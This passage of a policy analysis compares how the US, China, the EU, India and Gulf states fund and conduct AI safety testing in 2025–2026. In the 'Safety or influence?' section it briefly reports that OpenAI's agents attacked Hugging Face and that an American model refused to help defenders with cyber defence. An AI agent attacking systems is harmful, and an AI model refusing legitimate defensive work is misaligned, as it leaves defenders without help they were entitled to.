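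The theory that strategic culture shapes how a state responds to AI risk evidence can be tested only if its defenders say beforehand which responses the culture excludes. The more responses they exclude, the more support the theory gains when governments behave as predicted. Suppose there are ten possible responses to a finding and the theory is that culture rules out one. If culture in fact had no influence, and a government was equally likely to choose any of the ten, five independent decisions would all avoid the excluded response 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). If culture did rule it out, they would always avoid it. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.59, or about 1.7, which would raise an analyst's confidence in the theory from 50 to 63 per cent. If the theory excluded five of the ten responses, five decisions would all avoid them by chance only 3 per cent of the time, and confidence would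 rise from 50 to 97 per cent.

The American record makes it hard to define a narrow range of positions. In three years the United States signed a declaration on frontier risk, rejected global governance, ordered a company to cut off foreign users, and opened safety talks with its main rival. A range wide enough to include all of these would also include much of what the other governments did. It might still exclude putting American laboratories under a binding international regulator, which neither Biden nor Trump proposed. But as long as the United States leads in AI, its interests are enough to explain why neither did.

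Another defence draws on Johnston's idea that a country contains several strands of strategic culture. Biden and Trump may have represented different American strands. If so, the election decided which strand made policy, and an analyst would need to know who won to predict policy. In practice, this is the same as explaining policy by the government in office.

A change in the technological lead would be a better test. If Chinese models clearly overtook American ones, the United States would have more reason to want a binding limit on frontier development, but a deep aversion to foreign control would still lead officials to refuse it. China's interests would move the other way, making its support for UN governance harder to maintain. If both governments kept their present positions after the lead changed, culture would be a much stronger explanation than it is now. Until then, the next change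 of American president, due in January 2029, may show which of today's positions are specific to the Trump administration.

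## Records of contribution: what each state gives to AI safety

Talking about AI risk requires almost nothing of officials, while testing models and enforcing rules require money, staff and sometimes secrets. Records of what states contribute are therefore a useful check on what their officials say. But these records mislead if they mix contribution with capacity, because a country with enormous data centres may be able to do a great deal for AI safety and still do nothing. In their comparison of national AI policies, Prabhakar and colleagues separate the two by giving a government no credit just for having more computing power or a larger economy.

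### The American testing centre

The Trump administration turned the AI safety institute it inherited into CAISI, which the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". By November 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, both of which began under Joe Biden. The think tank IFP puts the 2026 total at about $15 million, including a federal loan, and estimates that even a limited version of the centre needs $26 million a year.

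The centre's British counterpart, AISI, has an annual budget about eight times as large, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The American economy is also roughly eight times the size of Britain's, so Britain spends about 64 times as much relative to its economy. That comparison is a little unfair to the United States, because NIST, the standards institute that houses the centre, got $55 million for AI research and measurement, including the centre's $10 million, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from members of Congress. If all $55 million counted as safety work, Britain would still spend about 12 times as much relative to its economy. The United States also spends money on classified cyber tests under Executive Order 14409, but the amount isn't public.

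The centre has better access to models than its budget suggests. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, it has testing agreements with five leading developers and renegotiated the two oldest, with Anthropic and OpenAI, to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) adds that officials can test models before and after release, and that developers may supply versions with reduced safeguards. These versions are useful because a fully protected model may refuse a dangerous request, and testers then learn little about what it could have done.

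Other countries benefit only if they hear the results, and in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that testing continued. It adds that the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none from the American centre. American testers may have reported problems privately, but a foreign bank can't use those reports to protect itself.

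The centre also has little independence. In April the White House removed its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and his replacement resigned within months. In October The Information reported that three senior officials would move to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or tone down findings to please the industry, while others thought that being closer to Trump might bring the centre more attention and money.

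NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) shows a request to raise the centre's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. The stated purposes include the global adoption of American AI and dominance over foreign competitors. If Congress approves the request, a record based only on spending will show the American contribution more than doubling, whether or not anyone in the government has become more worried about AI risk.

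### China's distributed network

China has no single equivalent of AISI or CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which China presented at the Paris summit in February 2025, is a network of organisations. Paul Triolo, in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, describes a rough division of labour. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds tools for testing models, including OpenCompass, a platform that covers hundreds of benchmarks. Tsinghua University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance work more on international standards and on deciding which risks to test for.

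The Shanghai laboratory receives government support, does commercial work and trains its own models, so it may have to evaluate its own competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, or that its findings affect whether regulators approve a model. Regulators hold the power to require security assessments before launch.

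China also offers evaluation work to other countries. According to Tanner and colleagues, a state-affiliated Chinese institute invited organisations around the world to pool their testing capabilities and benchmarks at a UN summit in Geneva in July 2026. At the Shanghai conference, Graylin heard unprompted support for an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Support in conversation does not commit anyone to act, and a stronger sign would be a Chinese developer giving foreign evaluators a model before its release.

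### Europe's staff and legal powers

The EU's main contribution is legal. Since August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to require developers of general-purpose models to provide information and, where necessary, access to the models. To get the same access, American officials have to rely on voluntary agreements or on pressure of the kind they put on Anthropic in June.

It is less clear whether the office has enough people to use these powers. Before they took effect, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the safety and compliance units together, with about 40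 more posts expected in 2027, which would bring the total to about 111. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

Developers, most of them American, pay for the evaluations that the AI Act requires. The EU can therefore produce a lot of safety work with little public money, and people elsewhere benefit when a company sells them the same model it tested for Europe. An American official could fairly object that others are paying for Europe's contribution.

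### Who tests together

The international network of AI safety institutes has ten members, including the United States, the EU, Britain, Singapore and Kenya. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists no institute from China, India or the Gulf. In late 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name, as the United States had done with its own institute. Britain became the network's coordinator at the same time.

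*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each member did in the network's three published joint tests, from November 2024 to July 2025. The United States helped lead the first and took part in the second but not the third. The third test, on AI agents, covered fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. Its report, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), says the aim was to improve testing methods more than to measure particular models. A government could therefore join because it wanted better tests, even if it had no firm view of how dangerous the models were.

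Member institutes also differ greatly in what they do. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the agent tests on cybersecurity, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Kenya designed new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the lead institute ran them and scored them with its own tools. There is no record of Canada running models in any of the exercises either, so national wealth doesn't fully explain who does what. The documents don't show whether Canada and Kenya chose these roles.

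The exercise on agents also tested Hindi and Telugu, with no Indian institute involved. The automated judges were least reliable in those two languages and Kiswahili. India therefore received some safety research without contributing to it, but the results were less reliable for its languages than for most others. Adan and colleagues can't show that the absence of Indian testers caused the errors, although native speakers would have been well placed to catch them.

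India has had an AI Safety Institute since early 2025, when its IT ministry announced a hub that would work with universities and other partners. In the table, "not researched" marks a gap in the comparison and does not mean a state gives nothing. "No figure" means the sources discussed here don't give an amount.

| Contribution | United States | China | European Union | India | Gulf states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
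| Budget and staff | $10m, or about $15m with a loan (fiscal 2026) | Several bodies; no figure | 71 staff in two AI Office units (August 2026); no budget figure | Not researched | Not researched |
| Joint testing (2024–2025) | In two exercises, absent from the third | Not a network member | Member; ran tests in 2025 | Not a network member | No members |
| Information shared | Model assessments until June 2026 | OpenCompass benchmarks (2026) | Joint results and a Code of Practice (2025) | Incident database proposed (2025) | Not researched |
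| Access for evaluators | Voluntary agreements with five developers (2024–2026) | State assessments; independent access unclear (2026) | Compulsory where necessary (from August 2026) | Not researched | Not researched |
| Binding duties on developers | No federal testing duty; some state laws (2026) | Registration and security assessment (since 2023) | Evaluation, mitigation and incident reports (since 2025) | Existing laws; no separate AI law (2025) | Ethics principles in the UAE and Saudi Arabia; other duties not researched |
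| Research funding | $55m for NIST's AI work, including the testing centre (fiscal 2026) | No figure | No figure | Not researched | Not researched |

The gaps in the records are largest where the comparison most needs evidence. Gulf funds have invested heavily in AI companies and data centres. These investments add capacity, but they should count as contributions to safety only if some of the money pays for safety work.

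### Pax Silica and the World AI Cooperation Organization

Two newer coalitions have attracted more governments than the testing network has. The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare minerals. Its founding declaration is not binding. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories, including the EU, after a summit in June 2026. At that summit, the United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI.

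The State Department then offered money for three projects, each worth between $1 million and $50 million. A $50 million award would be five times the American testing centre's annual appropriation. The money would fund a platform that records where chips, AI equipment and critical minerals come from and speeds them through customs, starting with a trial in Panama's ports. The platform is mainly meant to move goods between trusted partners, but its records, if reliable, might also reduce some risks by making it harder to smuggle chips to a hostile group.

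China's World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, gained 29 founding signatories on 16 July 2026. Its main purpose is to help developing countries get infrastructure and skills. Graylin and colleagues name ten reported founders besides China, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and Pakistan. India and the Gulf states are not among the ten, but another 18 founders are unnamed. Xi Jinping also promised 5,000 AI training places for people from developing countries over five years, and cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations.

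Training can support safety, because a country with no engineers can't test the models its hospitals use or repair its banks' software after an AI attack. But a training course could just as easily teach officials to run Chinese models. The organisation's first work programme should make it clearer whether its training serves safety, particularly if the programme pays for evaluation or incident response.

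So far Pax Silica mainly offers members a place in the American supply chain, and the Chinese organisation mainly offers training and infrastructure. Tanner and Graylin and their colleagues mention no duty on members of either coalition to test models, report incidents or limit development. Joining requires little of a state, which helps explain how Kazakhstan could reportedly join both.

### Does concern predict contribution?

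No government in this comparison has published a probability of harm, so this section has to use stated concern in place of a risk estimate. Stated concern predicts the EU's record fairly well. European documents list catastrophic risks, and European law requires developers to address them.

The American record is a problem for that explanation. Biden's government signed the Bletchley declaration on frontier risk, and Trump's vice-president spoke in Paris about AI's opportunities, yet the testing centre's appropriation stayed at $10 million. Capacity doesn't explain the record either, since the United States has the leading developers and a much larger economy than Britain but spends far less on its testing body. Nor can cost be the obstacle, because in July 2026 the government pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research, a commitment that involved the White House's science office (Kovac,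 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). American institutions may be part of the answer, as Congress sets the budget and a congressional rule on spending ceilings blocked an attempt to authorise more for the centre.

Cost explains binding duties much better. The United States has the most frontier developers and no federal duty to test their models. Europe has few, so strict rules cost it less. China has binding rules despite its large AI industry, but they mostly protect the state's control of information, which its leaders value anyway. India is harder to explain because it has few frontier developers to burden but still prefers voluntary measures. India would fit if the benefits Indians would lose through delay were also counted, but adding that loss after seeing India's choice would be circular.

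Alliances predict joint testing better than wealth or concern about AI risk. Most network members are close partners of the United States, and China is outside despite its large testing community. Sharing tests for dangerous capabilities is riskier with a rival than with an ally. Kenya's membership shows that a country without much computing power can still join. The membership list does not show whether India asked to join, declined an invitation or never received one.

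### Two cases that look contradictory

Michael Kratsios told the Delhi summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. Five months later he told a House committee that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" for testing models. These positions are compatible because a national centre gives American officials information about American and foreign models without giving any foreign body power over them. Kratsios may support the centre because he is quite worried about dangerous models, or because he wants tests that help American companies win foreign customers' trust.

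India looks like the opposite case. Its IT minister endorsed the second International AI Safety Report's approach to dangerous capabilities, and its finance minister called the threat from Mythos unprecedented, but India is absent from the network that tests models jointly. India has also hosted a global summit and spent money on its own safety institute, so it would be premature to call it a free-rider. Its officials also have reason to want computing power before they join a testing exercise. Adan and colleagues found that African institutions often supplied data, languages and tasks while others controlled the equipment and the methods, and Indian officials might decide to build a laboratory first to avoid the same position.

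### Why five cases are too few

Suppose an analyst ranks the five states by stated concern and then by contribution. Five items can be ordered in 120 ways, so if concern and contribution were unrelated, the two rankings would have a 1 in 120 chance of being identical. The chance that they would be identical or differ only by a swap of two neighbours is 5 in 120, or about 4 per cent. Only a nearly perfect match would therefore meet the usual 5 per cent standard for statistical significance.

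The table has six kinds of contribution, and an analyst could try to explain each by concern, capacity or cost, which makes 18 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and no factor was related to any contribution, an analyst who made all 18 would still have about a 54 per cent chance of finding at least one nearly perfect match.

The cases also overlap, and some are not single states. The EU belongs to the testing network alongside France, one of its members, and the Gulf column combines three governments. Europe has both high stated concern and low costs, so we can't tell from its strict rules which of the two mattered. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African projects and still described their main finding as a documented pattern, not a statistical result. A better test would use several dozen countries and measure their stated concern before recording their budgets.

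### Safety or influence?

Governments also disagree about what belongs in the table. Chinese officials could list their country's open models as a contribution, because anyone can run them without a foreign company's permission. Kristy Loke, in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, recounts that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the defenders used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, after an American model refused to help them with cyber defence. Openness clearly helped on that occasion, but attackers can download an open model as easily as defenders can.

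American officials could list export controls and supply-chain security as contributions to AI safety, since keeping advanced chips from a hostile military may prevent attacks. The same measures look like containment to Beijing, and some of Graylin's Chinese contacts considered the chip controls bad for safety.

One way to compare such claims is to ask whether the contribution would make a country safer even if that country bought nothing from the contributor and took no side in the contributor's rivalry. A published model evaluation passes easily, as long as it doesn't reveal too much to attackers. A training course passes if its graduates can use what they learned to test anyone's models. A customs platform open only to partners mostly fails, and so does an evaluation that stays in a government's files. By this standard, the United States could have increased its contribution in 2026 at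 almost no cost by letting its testing centre keep publishing.
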